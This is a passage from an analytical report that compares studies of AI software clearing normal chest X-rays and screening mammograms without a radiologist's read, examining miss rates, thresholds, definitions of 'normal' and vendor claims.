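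Because the labels come from the original reports, an X-ray counts as correctly cleared if ChestLink and the person who wrote the report both missed an abnormality. Suppose the Danish researchers had also relied on the original reports, and those reports had missed six of the ten abnormal X-rays that ChestLink cleared. They would have counted four misses instead of ten and calculated a false omission rate of about 3% instead of 7.7%. Such shared misses may be one reason the Birmingham rate for any abnormality is lower than the Danish one.

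Text-analysis software also makes mistakes. Reviewers can correct it when it misreads a normal report as abnormal, because they check every apparent disagreement with ChestLink. But if it misreads an abnormal report as normal, nobody reviews the case and a real disagreement stays hidden. Keski-Filppula and colleagues checked all 1,499 reports that the software had classed as normal on X-rays that ChestLink had cleared. Eight described abnormalities, including a suspected rib fracture and three suspected areas of pneumonia. The two radiologists judged all eight normal or insignificant. At the same rate, about 50 abnormal reports would be hidden among Birmingham's cleared X-rays, although the team there used a different, separately validated program.

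Neither kind of label shows for certain whether a patient was ill. Keski-Filppula and colleagues had no CT scans or later records to confirm their findings. Only follow-up would reveal a small tumour that nobody noticed on the X-ray.

The Birmingham team may be able to supply some of that. Aditya Kale, a radiologist and the hospital's lead for auditing medical algorithms, says in an interview on Oxipit's website (*Dr. Aditya Kale*) that the X-rays date from 2018. The hospital therefore knows what happened to many of the patients afterwards. His team was modelling what would have followed if ChestLink had missed particular diagnoses.

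Kale also gives results for a larger set of X-rays, covering a whole year. ChestLink disagreed with the reports in 4% of cases, which fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the disagreements. Kale describes this as ChestLink missing 1% of the cases that should count as abnormal. But if the percentages are shares of cleared X-rays, as in the conference results, about 1 in 100 of ChestLink's normal reports would be wrong. With just under 15,000 cleared X-rays, that is roughly 150 wrong reports a year at one large hospital organisation.

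Most of the 150 would probably be minor. If the earlier rate of 0.15% for clinically significant disagreements held for the full year, about 22 would matter to the patient. *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025) presents the work as a retrospective validation, and Kale does not think it justifies immediate use. He would first run ChestLink in the background for a period, and he warns that even a small error rate would produce many more errors if ChestLink were adopted nationally.

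### The company's figures

Sectra (2026) calls ChestLink "one of the most clinically validated examples of autonomous AI in radiology." That may well be true, since very few radiology products work autonomously.

The first claim, a sensitivity of 99.9%, appears on Sectra's product page *Oxipit* and in a press release from Oxipit (2026). Neither cites a supporting study or defines what counts as abnormal. The Danish result of 99.8% for critical abnormalities is compatible with the claim, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 99.1% to 99.9%. The Oulu result, also 99.8%, is compatible too, though it depends on the re-reading.

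The claimed sensitivity of 99.9% does not fit the Danish data for abnormalities of any kind, where ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1% (interval 98.3% to 99.6%). At that rate, it misses nine of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays instead of one. ChestLink cleared ten abnormal X-rays in Denmark, and at 99.9% it would have cleared about one.

Results for ChestEye, Oxipit's other chest X-ray product, do not apply to ChestLink. ChestEye marks findings for a radiologist who also reads the image. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, ChestEye labelled 1,089 of 1,470 X-rays, mostly of outpatients, as free of heart and lung findings. These included 93 of the 263 abnormal X-rays, so ChestEye missed 35% of the abnormal ones.

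Yet the share of ChestEye's "normal" labels that were wrong, 8.5%, was close to ChestLink's 7.7% in Denmark, where ChestLink missed only 1% of abnormal X-rays. The shares were close because 18% of the X-rays in the ChestEye study were abnormal, compared with 72% in the Danish study. A hospital that looked only at the share of wrong normal reports could wrongly conclude that the two products perform equally well.

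The second claim, about how much reading ChestLink removes, has been worded in different ways. Oxipit has said ChestLink can automate up to 40% of *normal* chest X-rays. According to a company profile on the listing site Populer, it removes up to 40% of "studies" from radiologists' workloads, without the word "normal". In its certification announcement, Oxipit gave the figure as up to 30% of the daily workflow.

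The figure of 40% of normal X-rays is high but believable. ChestLink cleared 36% of normal X-rays in Oulu, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues report a range of 10% to 55% across earlier tests on about a million X-rays. The 40% is also consistent with the figure of 30% of all X-rays. If 80% of a clinic's X-rays are normal and ChestLink clears 40% of those, it clears 32% of the total.

None of the three tests had a patient mix like that. Even in Oulu, where all the patients came from primary care, only 48% of the X-rays were normal. Many of the people its health centres see have chronic illnesses. If 80% of a clinic's X-rays were normal, ChestLink would clear roughly 21% to 29% of the total, assuming it performed as it did in the three tests. At the Danish hospitals, only 28% of the X-rays were normal, so ChestLink could not have cleared 40% of the total without clearing some abnormal ones.

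Vasilev and colleagues also mix up these denominators. They list 28.0% as the share of X-rays that ChestLink sorted autonomously in the Danish study, but that is the share of normal X-rays it sorted autonomously. The method they use for most of the other studies in the same table would give 8.5%.

The Danish clearance share of 8.5% also leaves out the bedside images that ChestLink cannot clear. The Birmingham hospital took nearly 200,000 chest X-rays in the year. Of these, 140,000 were suitable for ChestLink, including about 63,000 that were normal. ChestLink cleared just under 15,000, which is 23.4% of the suitable normal X-rays, 10.5% of all suitable X-rays and about 7.4% of all the X-rays the hospital took. Kale gives 10.5% as the reduction in workload across all studies, but a radiology department planning its staffing would need the 7.4% figure.

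## Why do results for chest X-rays differ so much between studies?

ChestLink cleared between 8% and 18% of the X-rays in its three tests. In studies of other products, the share cleared ranged from 15% to almost 100%, and the false omission rate from less than 0.1% to about 40%. The results differ partly because the software differs, but also because the researchers defined "normal" differently, tested different kinds of patients and chose different thresholds.

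### Normal, or only unremarkable

Nash and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. An older person's X-ray often shows a calcified aorta, a worn spine or the wires from an old heart operation. A radiologist who finds nothing else will usually send a reassuring report, although the X-ray is not strictly normal. Nash and colleagues add that the right definition may depend on the patient. A change that is harmless in someone with chronic lung disease could matter in a healthy 25-year-old.

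*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorts chest X-rays into three categories, which RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes. A completely normal X-ray has no findings, an unremarkable one has only minor findings from a predefined list, and a remarkable one has at least one abnormal finding. A strict definition of "normal" includes only completely normal X-rays, while a broad one also includes unremarkable X-rays. *Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, which covers 15,000 US outpatients, uses the term "no actionable disease" for the broad category.

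The Dutch test of Lunit's program, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, allows a direct comparison of definitions. Three chest radiologists graded 1,670 X-rays from two hospitals as normal, clinically irrelevant, clinically relevant, urgent or critical. They had the original reports and usually a side view, but no earlier images or CT scans. The number of misses depends on which grades count as abnormal:

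| Cleared X-rays with | Cautious threshold (314 cleared) | Vendor's default threshold (753 cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 60 (19%) | 311 (41%) |
| A clinically relevant finding or worse | 15 (4.8%) | 109 (14%) |
| An urgent or critical finding | 4 (1.3%) | 28 (3.7%) |

At the cautious threshold, one of the four urgent findings that Lunit's program missed was serious. A CT scan confirmed that it was a mass at the root of the left lung. The program checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest, which may be why it missed the mass. Another of the four was a harmless lymph node that earlier CT scans had identified. Researchers also grade the same finding differently. The Dutch radiologists counted old rib fractures as clinically relevant, but the radiologists in Oulu dismissed them.

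The definition of an abnormal X-ray affects how many X-rays the software clears only by changing where researchers can put the threshold. The Dutch team chose the cautious threshold so that 95% of X-rays with any finding stayed with a radiologist, which allowed 60 misses among 1,191 abnormal X-rays. If the team had ignored irrelevant findings, only 859 X-rays would have counted as abnormal, and the same target would have allowed about 43 misses. At the cautious threshold, the software missed only 15 of these, so the team could have cleared more than the 314 X-rays it did and still met the target.

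The definition of normal matters just as much for ChestLink. According to the image captions published by RSNA, nine of its ten misses in Denmark were unremarkable findings, such as an extra rib in the neck or slight wear in the spine. A broad definition of normal would leave one miss, the faint pneumonia, and that X-ray was also labelled normal in the original report.

### Healthier and sicker patients

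*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) used one of the broadest definitions of normal, counting any X-ray that required no further imaging or follow-up. The study included 522 X-rays of adults whom family doctors and outpatient clinics had sent to six hospitals in the Frimley health trust in England. By this definition 88% were normal, compared with 48% among the primary care patients in Oulu. The patients may have differed, but much of that gap probably comes from the definition.

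The software, qXR, cleared 348 of the 522 X-rays (67%) and missed two abnormalities. One was a faint shadow that turned out to be cancer. The other was a suspicious fullness near the right lung root, but a later CT scan was normal. A newer version of qXR detected the cancer when Kumar and colleagues tested it on the same X-ray.

Only 64 of the X-rays were abnormal, so the sensitivity of 96.9% has a wide confidence interval, from 89.2% to 99.6%. The reference standard was the consensus of two radiologists, who could see the original report. Five of the seven authors work for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

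Researchers have also tested qXR at visa-screening centres in the United Arab Emirates and at a hospital trust in East Kent, England. Vasilev and colleagues give the figures for both tests, which make it possible to compare one product across three groups of patients:

| | Visa screening | Frimley | East Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,309,443 | 522 | 993 |
| Share abnormal | 1.5% | 12% | 50% |
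| Share of normal X-rays cleared | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| Clearance share | 71.5% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| Misses among cleared X-rays | 749 (0.08%) | 2 (0.6%) | 3 (0.8%) |

The software cleared about three-quarters of the normal X-rays in each place. It cleared 71.5% of all X-rays in one place but only 39.3% in East Kent, because half of the X-rays there were abnormal. Software versions and definitions may have differed between the tests, so the comparison is inexact, but patient mix explains most of the difference.

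The false omission rate would also change with the share of X-rays that are normal. Keeping qXR's sensitivity and specificity constant, Kumar and colleagues calculated that about 0.5% of cleared X-rays would be abnormal if 90% of all X-rays were normal, and 11% if only 25% were.

Emergency patients are among the sicker groups studied. *Real-World evaluation of an AI triaging system for chest X-rays* (Sridharan, Seah Xin Hui and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of Lunit's triage software at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The study was prospective, meaning the researchers ran the software on new X-rays as they arrived. It covered 20,944 emergency department X-rays from August to December 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings*. The software sorted them into normal, non-urgent and urgent, and 43 radiologists did the same without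 seeing its results.

The software recognised 89% of the X-rays that the radiologists called normal. AuntMinnie reports that 28.6% of the X-rays were normal. Whether the radiologists or the software produced that figure, the accuracy figures imply that the software called about 30% of all the X-rays normal. The radiologists disagreed with about 17% of those normal results, or roughly 1,000 X-rays in five months.

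The severity of those 1,000 matters more than their number. The software put 18% of the urgent X-rays in a lower category. Under autonomous rule-out, a radiologist would still read any that went into "non-urgent", but any that went into "normal" would be serious misses.

*Diagnosis of normal chest radiographs using an autonomous deep-learning algorithm* (Dyer, Dillard and colleagues, 2021), the fourth study, was written entirely by people affiliated with the vendor, Behold.ai. The company's software cleared 15.0% of 3,887 X-rays from emergency departments, family doctors and outpatient clinics in the UK, with 13 misses. Vasilev and colleagues quote a miss rate of 0.33%, which is 13 divided by all 3,887 X-rays. Among the roughly 583 cleared X-rays, the rate was 2.2%.

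Vasilev and colleagues compare the 0.33% rate with radiologists' 13.5%, but the comparison is hardly fair because the software cleared only 15% of the X-rays.

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Behold.ai's software cleared 20% of X-rays from patients referred by family doctors, a larger share than in an earlier study. Healthier patients would explain the increase, although the software may also have changed between the studies.

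### The choice of threshold

Plesner and colleagues (2024) varied only the threshold and kept the patients and the definition the same. They used consecutive X-rays of 1,961 adults, taken at four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. Two chest radiologists classed 1,231 of the X-rays (62.8%) as remarkable and the other 730, including the completely normal ones, as unremarkable.

The software was Annalise.ai's Enterprise CXR, which detects up to 124 findings. The company regards 39 of these as unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*. For the study, the company rescaled the scores for the other 85 findings and used the highest as the overall score. The product was not approved for this use.

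The misses, clearance shares and false omission rates in this table follow from the published sensitivities and are approximate:

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared | Clearance share | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | 25 | 21% | 6.1% |

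Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% doubles the clearance share. It clears another 165 unremarkable X-rays and adds about 11 misses, or 15 more cleared for each added miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% is a much worse trade-off, clearing only 41 more unremarkable X-rays and adding about 13 misses.

Plesner told RSNA that the software could have reported more than 20% of all X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. That share requires the 98.0% threshold, at which the software would have cleared an X-ray showing a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. The original report had mentioned the tumour and referred the patient for a CT scan, so the software would have introduced a new error. At 99.0%, it would have left that X-ray for a radiologist.

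Plesner and colleagues also asked whether the software's mistakes were worse than the radiologists'. The original reports had classed 158 remarkable X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers set the software to the same sensitivity, so that it also missed 158. Another chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the original report. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked that someone had already acted on the finding, or called for follow-up imaging in the report. It was clinically significant if the finding required some other action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but required no action.

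| Grade of miss | Software | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant (P = .01). Plesner attributes it to radiologists interpreting findings in light of the patient's situation, which the software does not know. They may deliberately omit trivial findings but look harder for those that would be dangerous in that patient. He concludes that software must be more sensitive than radiologists to be equally safe. In this study, the software's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level, 1.1% of remarkable X-rays, when its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

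I would not treat 95.4% as a safe minimum, because the software's net misses would add to the radiologists' own mistakes in the remaining X-rays.

The 2024 study also suggests that ChestLink's low clearance share mostly reflects the strict definition of "normal" used to measure it. ChestLink cleared 28% of normal X-rays in Denmark at a sensitivity of 99.1%, while Annalise's software cleared 47% at almost the same sensitivity, but the ChestLink figure used the strict definition and the Annalise figure used the broad one. On the broad definition, ChestLink cleared 8.5% of all X-rays with one miss, and Annalise's software, at its strictest threshold, cleared about 9% with roughly one miss. The patients and the lists of minor findings were not identical, so this does not prove that the products are equally good.

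Kumar and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They used the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 and calculated that lowering it to 0.15 would have avoided both misses. The share of normal X-rays cleared would have fallen from 76% to 52%, and the share of all X-rays cleared from 67% to about 46%. But the study included only 64 abnormal X-rays, so even with no misses among them, the software's true miss rate could be almost 5%, by the rule of three.

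Neither team tested these thresholds on a separate set of X-rays. The 99.9% setting is especially fragile because it depends on one or two X-rays.

### The pooled results

Vasilev and colleagues combined 11 studies in a rapid evidence assessment, a faster and less exhaustive form of systematic review. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). The pooled specificity was 94.8%, but its confidence interval (53.0% to 99.7%) is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless for planning. The clearance share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, with a weighted average of 42.3%.

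Vasilev and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the patients. In their analysis, the distinction between general and hospital populations accounted for all the differences between studies. Their table gives reason to doubt this, because two studies they class as general population found very different shares of abnormal X-rays, about 45% in a Moscow screening study and 0.3% in an Indian study. Differences in health could hardly produce a gap that large, so the two studies must have counted abnormalities in very different ways.

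The Indian software cleared the highest share of X-rays, 99.8% of about a million. It also cleared a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033). Because abnormalities were so rare, its false omission rate was still only 0.1%.

In the Moscow study, the software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays with 290 misses. The table lists no normal X-rays among those it held back, which implies a specificity of exactly 100% in more than 300,000 normal X-rays. That is hard to believe, but it would make sense if the researchers had counted every X-ray that the software did not clear as abnormal. Vasilev and colleagues nevertheless propose 54.8% as the benchmark for practice. Several of them, including Vasilev, also ran the Moscow study.

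The table also contains errors. It lists the share of X-rays cleared in the Dutch study as 53.0%, but, as with ChestLink, that is the share of normal X-rays cleared. The correct figure is 18.8%, or 15.1% if the total includes bedside and children's X-rays. For Singapore, the table lists 299 misses instead of roughly 1,000, apparently because the reviewers swapped the accuracy figures for "normal" and "not normal" results.

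The reviewers' assessment of study quality is more useful than their averages. They judged five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only two were prospective. They concluded that the technology is ready for clinical practice, which is much too confident given that they rated the overall certainty of the evidence as low.

### How often radiologists miss something

Radiologists' error rates also vary between studies. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) looked for missed findings in 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported at a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Software from Oxipit compared each image with its written report and flagged 5,289 X-rays where the two seemed to disagree. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these and selected 47, and the hospitals'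 radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses. These were 25 lung nodules or masses, six small collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

That is 0.14% of all the X-rays, but the true rate must be higher:

- Nobody reviewed the 79% of X-rays that the software did not flag, so shared misses could not count.
- The software looked for only a few kinds of finding, such as nodules, collapsed lungs and rib fractures.
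- The first reviewer spent an average of about three seconds on each flagged X-ray and had no earlier images for comparison.
- A nodule that a radiologist had described but wrongly called harmless did not count as missed.

Topff and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 1% to 3% between radiologists in everyday practice. They also cite two studies that found relevant abnormalities in 2.4% and 11.3% of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. In the 2024 Danish study, chest radiologists re-read every X-ray and found that the original reports had missed a critical or clinically significant finding in 58 of 1,961 (3.0%), about 20 times the Dutch rate.

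A miss rate for software from one study therefore cannot be fairly compared with a miss rate for radiologists from another. For a fair comparison, the software and the radiologists must judge the same X-rays by the same definition.

### The main studies side by side

Clearance shares are percentages of the X-rays that each study analysed. The Dutch row uses the cautious threshold, and the Annalise row uses the 99.0% setting.

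| Test | Setting | What counted as normal | Clearance share | Misses among cleared X-rays | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit, Netherlands | Two hospitals, 1,670 X-rays | No finding at all | 18.8% | 60 of 314 (19%), 15 of them clinically relevant or worse | Three chest radiologists |
| Behold.ai, UK | Emergency, family doctor and outpatient, 3,887 X-rays | Range of abnormalities not specified | 15.0% | 13 of about 583 (2.2%) | Radiologists' readings |
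| qXR, Frimley | Family doctor and outpatient, 522 X-rays | No follow-up needed | 66.7% | 2 of 348 (0.6%) | Two radiologists with the original report |
| Lunit, Singapore | Emergency department, 20,944 X-rays | Lowest of three grades | About 30% | About 17% | Readings by 43 radiologists |
| Annalise, Denmark | Four hospitals, 1,961 X-rays | Normal or unremarkable | About 18% | About 12 of 356 (3.4%) | Two chest radiologists |
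| ChestLink, Denmark | Four hospitals, 1,529 X-rays | No finding at all | 8.5% | 10 of 130 (7.7%), one of them critical | Three chest radiologists |
| ChestLink, Birmingham | Inpatients and outpatients, 82,761 X-rays | No abnormality in the report | About 12% | 426 of 9,821 (4.3%), 15 of them clinically significant | Original reports, sorted by software |

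## How many past mammograms could AI have cleared, and which cancers would it have missed?

When researchers ran AI on old screening mammograms, it could typically have cleared about a fifth of them while missing almost none of the cancers that radiologists had found. If it had cleared about half, it would have missed 0% to 10% of those cancers, depending on the software and the women in the study.

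These results come from simulations. Researchers collect mammograms from past years, together with the radiologists' decisions and records of which women had cancer. They run the AI on the images and choose a threshold score. Every exam that scores below it counts as cleared, as if no radiologist had read it, and every other exam keeps its original reading. They then count the cleared exams and the known cancers among them. They can also count avoided recalls, which are cases where radiologists called back a woman without cancer but the AI would have cleared her mammogram.

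Most of these studies count only screen-detected cancers, which radiologists found by recalling the woman after her mammogram. If AI would have cleared one of these mammograms, that is a net miss, because radiologists caught the cancer. Some studies also count interval cancers, which were diagnosed after radiologists had passed the mammogram as normal, so clearing those mammograms adds no net misses.

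### How misses grow as the threshold rises

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, tried every possible threshold of Transpara, a cancer detection program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara scores each exam from 1 to 10, and its developers calibrate it so that about a tenth of normal screening exams get each score. Clearing exams that scored 1 or 2 would have cut reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers. Clearing exams that scored 1 to 5 would have cut reading by 47% and missed 7% of the cancers.

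The sample was very unlike the exams in a screening programme. It contained 2,654 exams from nine earlier studies, including 653 with cancer and 768 with benign lesions, and about half came from ordinary clinical practice. The 47% seems to be the share of normal exams that scored below the threshold. For exams with benign lesions the share was 27%, and for those with cancer it was 7%, so the AI would have cleared roughly a third of the whole sample. In real screening, nearly all exams are normal, so the share of all exams cleared would be close to the share of normal exams cleared.

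Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues also found that clearing exams barely changed the radiologists' AUC, a summary measure of how well they rank exams with cancer above those without. But the AUC changes too little to show which threshold is safe. Clearing scores of 1 to 9 would have discarded 27.5% of the cancers but lowered the AUC by only 2%, partly because clearing exams also removes false alarms.

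In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) applied the same version of Transpara to the mammograms of 9,581 women screened in Malmö, Sweden. Double reading had found 68 cancers and led to 187 recalls of women without cancer.

| Scores cleared | Exams cleared | Cancers missed (of 68) | Recalls avoided (of 187) |
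|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,004 (10%) | 0 | 6 |
| 1–2 | 1,829 (19%) | 0 | 10 |
| 1–3 | 2,723 (28%) | 2 | 19 |
| 1–4 | 3,994 (42%) | 4 | 35 |
| 1–5 | 5,082 (53%) | 7 | 52 |

No woman with a score of 1 or 2 later had an interval cancer either. But the study included only 68 cancers, so by the rule of three, a threshold that missed none of them could still miss up to about 4% of cancers in general. The seven cancers missed at the highest threshold were 10% of the total, with a confidence interval from 3% to 18%.

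Three of those seven were tubular cancers of 7 mm or less, a slow-growing type with an excellent prognosis, so finding them later might have done little harm. Three others measured 20 mm, and one of these was high-grade. A panel of three radiologists judged six of the seven clearly visible, and Lång and colleagues could not explain the low scores. The seventh was invisible in the breast, and radiologists had recalled the woman because of an enlarged lymph node. These Malmö cases do not fit well with the suggestion by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues that radiologists also miss the cancers that AI misses, because they are hard to see. Six of the seven women did have dense breasts, in which cancers are generally harder to see.

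*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) tested a newer version of Transpara on a much larger set of 122,969 Norwegian exams, in which double reading had found 752 cancers. Clearing exams that scored 1 to 5 would have missed 17 of those cancers (2.3%), compared with 10% in Malmö. The newer version may well be more accurate, but the women and the radiologists also differed, and the Malmö figure comes from seven missed cancers.

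| Scores cleared | Reduction in reading | Cancers missed (of 752) | Share of women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 3.2% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 17 (2.3%) | 2.6% |
| 1–7 | 70% | 33 (4.4%) | 2.1% |
| 1–9 | 90% | 99 (13.2%) | 1.2% |

AI would miss cancers at a higher rate as it cleared more exams. Clearing the first half of the exams would miss one cancer for roughly every 3,600 exams. Clearing the next 20% would add one missed cancer per 1,500 exams, and the 20% after that would add one per 370.

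The most favourable figures come from Sweden. Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues, in *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms* (2020), found that a commercial program could have cleared the lowest-scoring 60% of exams without missing any screen-detected cancers. Clearing 70% would have missed 0.3% of these cancers, and clearing 80% would have missed 2.6%. The confidence interval for the 0.3% extends to 4.3%, so the true share missed could be much higher.

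The sample included 547 women with cancer and 6,817 healthy women. To imitate a population in which 0.7% of women have cancer, the simulation counted each healthy woman about eleven times. It also used high scores to find cancers that radiologists had missed. After a negative reading, the 5% of women with the highest scores would have had more sensitive tests. This group included 53 of the 200 women who later had interval cancers and 121 of the 347 whose cancers appeared at the next screen. The extra tests could more than make up for the few cancers missed by clearing, but only if they revealed the cancers at that point.

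### Who reads the exams that remain

The misses also depend on how many radiologists read the exams that the AI does not clear. Larsen and colleagues compared several arrangements that all clear scores of 1 to 5:

| Reading of scores 6–10 | Reduction in reading | Cancers missed (of 752) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read every exam | 50% | 17 |
| One radiologist up to a score of 7.5, two above it | 63% | 21 |
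| One radiologist reads every exam | 75% | 101 |

Removing the second radiologist from all the remaining exams would have caused 84 more missed cancers, about five times as many as the AI's clearing caused. Removing that radiologist only from exams with middling scores would have caused four more. Vara's certificate does not guarantee a second reader for the remaining exams, and a programme that adopted both rule-out and single reading could miss far more cancers because of single reading than because of rule-out.

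Lauritzen and colleagues (2022), in *An artificial intelligence based mammography screening protocol*, simulated AI screening on exams from the Danish Capital Region's screening programme in 2014 and 2015. The AI cleared exams with a score below 5 and recalled women with very high scores without a radiologist's read, and two radiologists read the rest. The reported 62.6% reduction in reading therefore includes recalls as well as cleared exams. They found that the protocol performed consistently across levels of breast density, which is some reassurance after the cancers missed in dense breasts in Malmö.

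Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an approach that refers uncertain cases to a radiologist. Vara funded the study and employed several of its authors. The full dataset of 1,193,197 exams from eight German screening sites includes the exams used to develop the software. The main results come from 82,851 exams, 2,793 of them with cancer, at two sites whose exams were not used in development.

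The approach applies two thresholds to the AI's score. Exams below the lower one count as normal, and exams above the upper one trigger a warning that Leibig and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist reads the exams in between without seeing the AI's result. At the main setting, the software labelled 63.0% of normal exams as normal. An individual radiologist's sensitivity rose from 87.2% to 89.8%, and specificity from 93.4% to 94.4%.

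However, the simulation covers only one of the two radiologists in double reading, so the other would still read every exam. The higher sensitivity also does not mean a screening programme would find more cancers, because double reading had already found every cancer in the data. The safety net could only recover cancers that the other radiologist had caught.

If both radiologists used the software, no human would read the exams it labelled normal. Leibig and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers would score above it. If that held for new exams, about 3% of the cancers that double reading now finds would be in exams that no one read. The safety net might make up for these by catching cancers that both radiologists miss, but the data contained no interval cancers to test this. Leibig and colleagues left the two-reader version to future research.

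A stricter lower threshold reduces the loss but clears fewer normal exams. In a separate test on exams from the original six sites, the software labelled 71.1% of normal exams as normal at a target sensitivity of 95%, 60.7% at 97% and 42.1% at 99%.

### A US system designed for rule-out

*A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2024) tested a system designed to clear mammograms with no human read. Whiterabbit.ai, which developed the system, funded the study and employed most of the authors, but a researcher outside the company controlled the data and analyses.

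Cancer detection software usually runs at a threshold where sensitivity and specificity are both around 85%. Rule-out requires much higher sensitivity, so Pedemonte and colleagues aimed for 99%. The resulting threshold was about 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an earlier version of the study, *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022).

The system first analyses each image separately. A second model then combines the results with the woman's age, her previous mammogram and the radiologist's assessment of it, if these are available. The developers trained the system and chose its threshold on exams from Washington University in St. Louis and a British database called OPTIMAM. They tested it on other exams from both sources and on exams from ONsite, a US chain of mammography clinics whose data they had not used in development.

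| | Washington University | ONsite | OPTIMAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams tested | 11,592 | 1,362 | 1,877 |
| Exams with cancer | 101 | 330 | 595 |
| Clearance share | 41.6% | 19.5% | 36.8% |
| Net misses | 0 of 95 | 0 of 322 | 2 of 552 |
| Reduction in recalls of women without cancer | 31.1% | 11.9% | 17.1% |
| Reduction in biopsies of women without cancer | 7.4% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Previous exam available | 71.2% | 4.1% | 35.8% |

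The shares of mammograms cleared and the reductions are adjusted to match the mix of women in ordinary screening. The reduction in biopsies at ONsite could be due to chance.

Two net misses among 969 cancers is a very good result, and better than the Norwegian one at a similar share of exams cleared. The result is less certain for Washington University alone, where the true loss could be as high as 3.8% of the cancers that radiologists detect. Pedemonte and colleagues write that the system left cancer detection unaffected, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 0.25 cancers per 1,000 exams. That would be about 4% of the cancers in a programme that finds 6 per 1,000.

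Clearing mammograms with AI would also avoid unnecessary recalls. The US has more of these to avoid, because its radiologists recall many more women than radiologists in Malmö do. At Washington University, radiologists' specificity would have risen from 88.9% to 92.4% with no loss of sensitivity. With double reading in the UK, the specificity of the final decision would have risen only from 97.1% to 97.6%, and sensitivity would have dropped from 92.8% to 92.4%.

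The system missed more cancers, cleared fewer exams and avoided fewer recalls on the newer of the study's two scanner models, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, than on the older Hologic Selenia. Pedemonte and colleagues think this is probably because the development data contained 4,867 exams with cancer from the older scanner and only 1,294 from the newer one. They suggest that each site and scanner might need its own threshold, although they used a single threshold throughout.

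A separate threshold for the newer scanner could not improve both sensitivity and the share of exams cleared. Improving both would probably require training the AI on more exams from that scanner. ONsite had the lowest share of exams cleared, but it also had almost no previous mammograms for comparison, so the scanner may not be the only reason.

The 41.6% at Washington University was high for its time. Pedemonte and colleagues compare it with a 2019 US simulation by Yala, Schuster and colleagues, *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, in which the software cleared 19.3% of exams at a sensitivity of 99.0%. They also cite a 2021 simulation by Raya-Povedano and colleagues on 15,987 exams that included both standard mammography and tomosynthesis, and report that it cleared 30.9% at a sensitivity of 97.8%.

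Rule-out is more attractive for tomosynthesis because radiologists take longer to read each exam, but these exams may also be harder for the software. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) describes a large study in which a commercial program matched or beat radiologists on standard mammograms but raised far more false alarms on tomosynthesis. More false alarms would mean fewer cleared exams at the same threshold. Pedemonte and colleagues tested only standard mammograms.

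Two simulations from 2026 had less favourable results. In the one by Shafie and colleagues, AI would have cleared 14% to 20% of exams at a target sensitivity of 98%. In the one by Bernstein and colleagues, the Mirai model would have cleared 36% of exams but missed about 4% of the cancers that radiologists had detected. Mirai is a general risk model and was not built for rule-out, which may explain part of the difference. Still, these results make it unwise to treat clearing 40% of exams with almost no missed cancers as typical.

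### What old mammograms cannot show

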